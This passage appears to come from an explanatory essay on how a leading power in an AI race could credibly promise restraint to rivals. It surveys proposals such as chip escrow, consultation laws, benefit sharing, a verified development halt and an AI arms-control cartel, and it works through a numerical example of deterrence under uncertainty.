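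A model that refused to design weapons could still help its owner become dominant by doing research with both peaceful and military uses. It could also help build a successor without this restriction. Developers might try to train each model to assist only with successors that kept the restriction, but this would make the AI harder to correct, and a badly chosen rule could become permanent.

A leader could also limit the weapons that AI helps it create. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to detect an attack, and its owner could feed it false evidence of one. Patell and Guest think narrower limits, such as making a missile disable itself in a rival's airspace, might be harder to evade because the missile would only have to detect its own location. Even limits that worked would not reassure rivals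 if the owner kept enough ordinary weapons to attack without the restricted ones.

### Laws that would outlast a president

Laws can reduce the type shift problem because a later president would have to change or break them, and doing so would cause some political damage. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state, and tighten the exceptions that let presidents hide covert operations from most of its members. Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill that never became law covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. It might not have covered an automated attack that ended within an hour.

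A consultation law would be a weak guarantee by itself. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by convincing a rival that those weapons were imminent.

Patell and Guest write about American promises and leave similar promises by other countries to future research. If China took the lead, its government would find such promises harder to make because it has no independent legislature or courts to enforce them. It would have to rely more on inspections or on assets that foreigners could seize.

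### Leaving assets where others can seize them

In an escrow arrangement, the leader would deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it broke its promise. In the worked example, the rising side could gain about 2.2 next year by refusing to hand over the guaranteed 22% share, so the deposit would have to be worth at least that much. If AI then made the yearly yield ten times larger, the rising side could gain about 22 by refusing, and the deposit would have to grow to match.

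A deposit returned on a fixed date also deters the leader only until that date, because the leader can wait to get it back and then attack. Patell and Guest propose using computer chips as the deposit, because the leader can keep using them while they are in escrow. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could continue indefinitely, though the United States would have to replace the chips as they became outdated.

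A dominant state might try to take its chips back by force. To be sure of saving them, it would have to strike the host and its rival at once, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone. The rival would also have to believe that the host would destroy the chips. A country that relied on American protection might not dare to destroy American property.

Automatic degradation would not require a host. If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would disable important American assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly similar provision, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm from the sensors could be disastrous, and an adversary would have a motive to cause one. Patell and Guest think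 the United States is very unlikely to accept such schemes today, and they are not sure that it should.

### Sharing benefits and developing AI together

A leader can also make peace more rewarding for its rivals. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests the rewards could include technology exchanges and joint AI development by American and Chinese companies. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time but depend on good behaviour.

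In such a deal, the leader would rather offer benefits it can stop, because these give the follower a continuing reason to cooperate. But the follower would be safer with benefits it could keep, such as a copy of a finished model and the chips to run it. According to Desmarais, Altman wrote in April that the answer to the lure of AGI was to share the technology so widely that nobody had sole control, which would take more than selling access to a model.

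Joint development could prevent much of the shift in power that makes a guarantee necessary. In the worked example, the declining side would not attack if it received all of this year's yield and the rising side's chance of victory grew from 50% to no more than about 58%. It would need no promise about later years. But the rising side would have to accept a much smaller advantage, and its partner might learn enough to race ahead alone.

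Mueller expects rewards to work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least in the near term. He adds that even a joint project without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour. Beijing could equally see such a project as an alliance against it, especially if the members also denied China chips.

### A verified halt and an AI cartel

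If the leading countries stopped developing more powerful AI, nobody would gain a decisive advantage or need to promise restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. They suggest tracking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. They would enforce the rules with the threat of sabotage, as in MAIM.

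In their chapter of the Kreps collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is so hard to inspect. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, in which civilian and military uses look almost the same and are spread through much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other weapons, but inspectors of an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. A country may therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to keep the agreement.

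This argument weakens proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it applies less to a limit on total computing power, because inspectors could count chips without reading the code that runs on them. They would still have trouble telling forbidden training from permitted work, and they would need to be confident that no large data centre was hidden.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Its members could put military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or add technical markers that inspectors would recognise. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could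 tell them apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government business, keep access to valuable markets and get state help with the cost of complying.

The proposal is designed for rivals of similar strength. Vaynman and Volpe assume that major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. These assumptions fit the leads seen so far but rule out a decisive lead, the kind that restraint is supposed to make less frightening. A commercial model could do the research that produced such a lead without carrying a military marker. The cartel might help with agreements on particular weapons, but it would give a follower little evidence of whether the leader would spare it.

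### Restraint compared with resilience

A leader can also prepare in case its promises fail, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend in their Rideout strategy, which relies on a resilient AI industry and does not involve slowing the race. Washington could begin this work alone, without convincing any rival of its intentions. But resilience does not remove a rival's motive to attack. Restraint addresses that motive but offers little protection if the rival remains afraid. A government could pursue both, though some measures conflict. For example, chips placed in a foreign country are useful as a deposit because the host can destroy them, but the Rideout strategy is meant to avoid that kind of vulnerability.

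Followers can become more resilient too. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. A follower that expected to withstand whatever the leader's AI produced would have less to fear from waiting. In the worked example, defences that kept the rising side's later chance of victory below 58% would prevent war as effectively as joint development, without the leader's help.

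*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Meanwhile, the United States would make its society and AI industry more robust and keep investing so as not to fall far behind. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. If he is right, each year's shift in power might be small enough to offset with modest concessions, but these would probably not be enough if automated AI research caused a sudden jump.

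### Whether partial reassurance is enough

One objection to restraint is that it concedes too much to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit from avoiding a war, and would give up only the ability to crush its rivals. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war. But Patell and Guest acknowledge that a rival might use the threat of attack to demand commitments well beyond respect for its sovereignty. The United States could reduce that danger by offering restraint before anyone threatened it, and by limiting the offer to its rivals' survival.

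Hendrycks and Khoja think the offer would fail because states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. They write that American assurances would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they argue that real rivals would be much less certain, so partial reassurance might be enough.

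Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if it were crushed and 20 if it fought a preventive war, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 20%. It believes there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would gain one if so. If it also believes that a dominant United States would crush it 80% of the time, the overall risk is 24% and it attacks. If American promises lower that last estimate to 60%, the overall risk falls to 18% and it waits. A rival that was certain of American dominance would wait only if the promises lowered the estimate to 20% or less.

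This is a good answer to the claim that trust must be complete to be useful. But the rival will become less uncertain as the leader approaches dominance, so promises that are enough at first may stop working when the danger is greatest. The leader would therefore need to start building stronger guarantees while a decisive advantage still seemed unlikely, which is also when it would have the least reason to accept the sacrifices they require.
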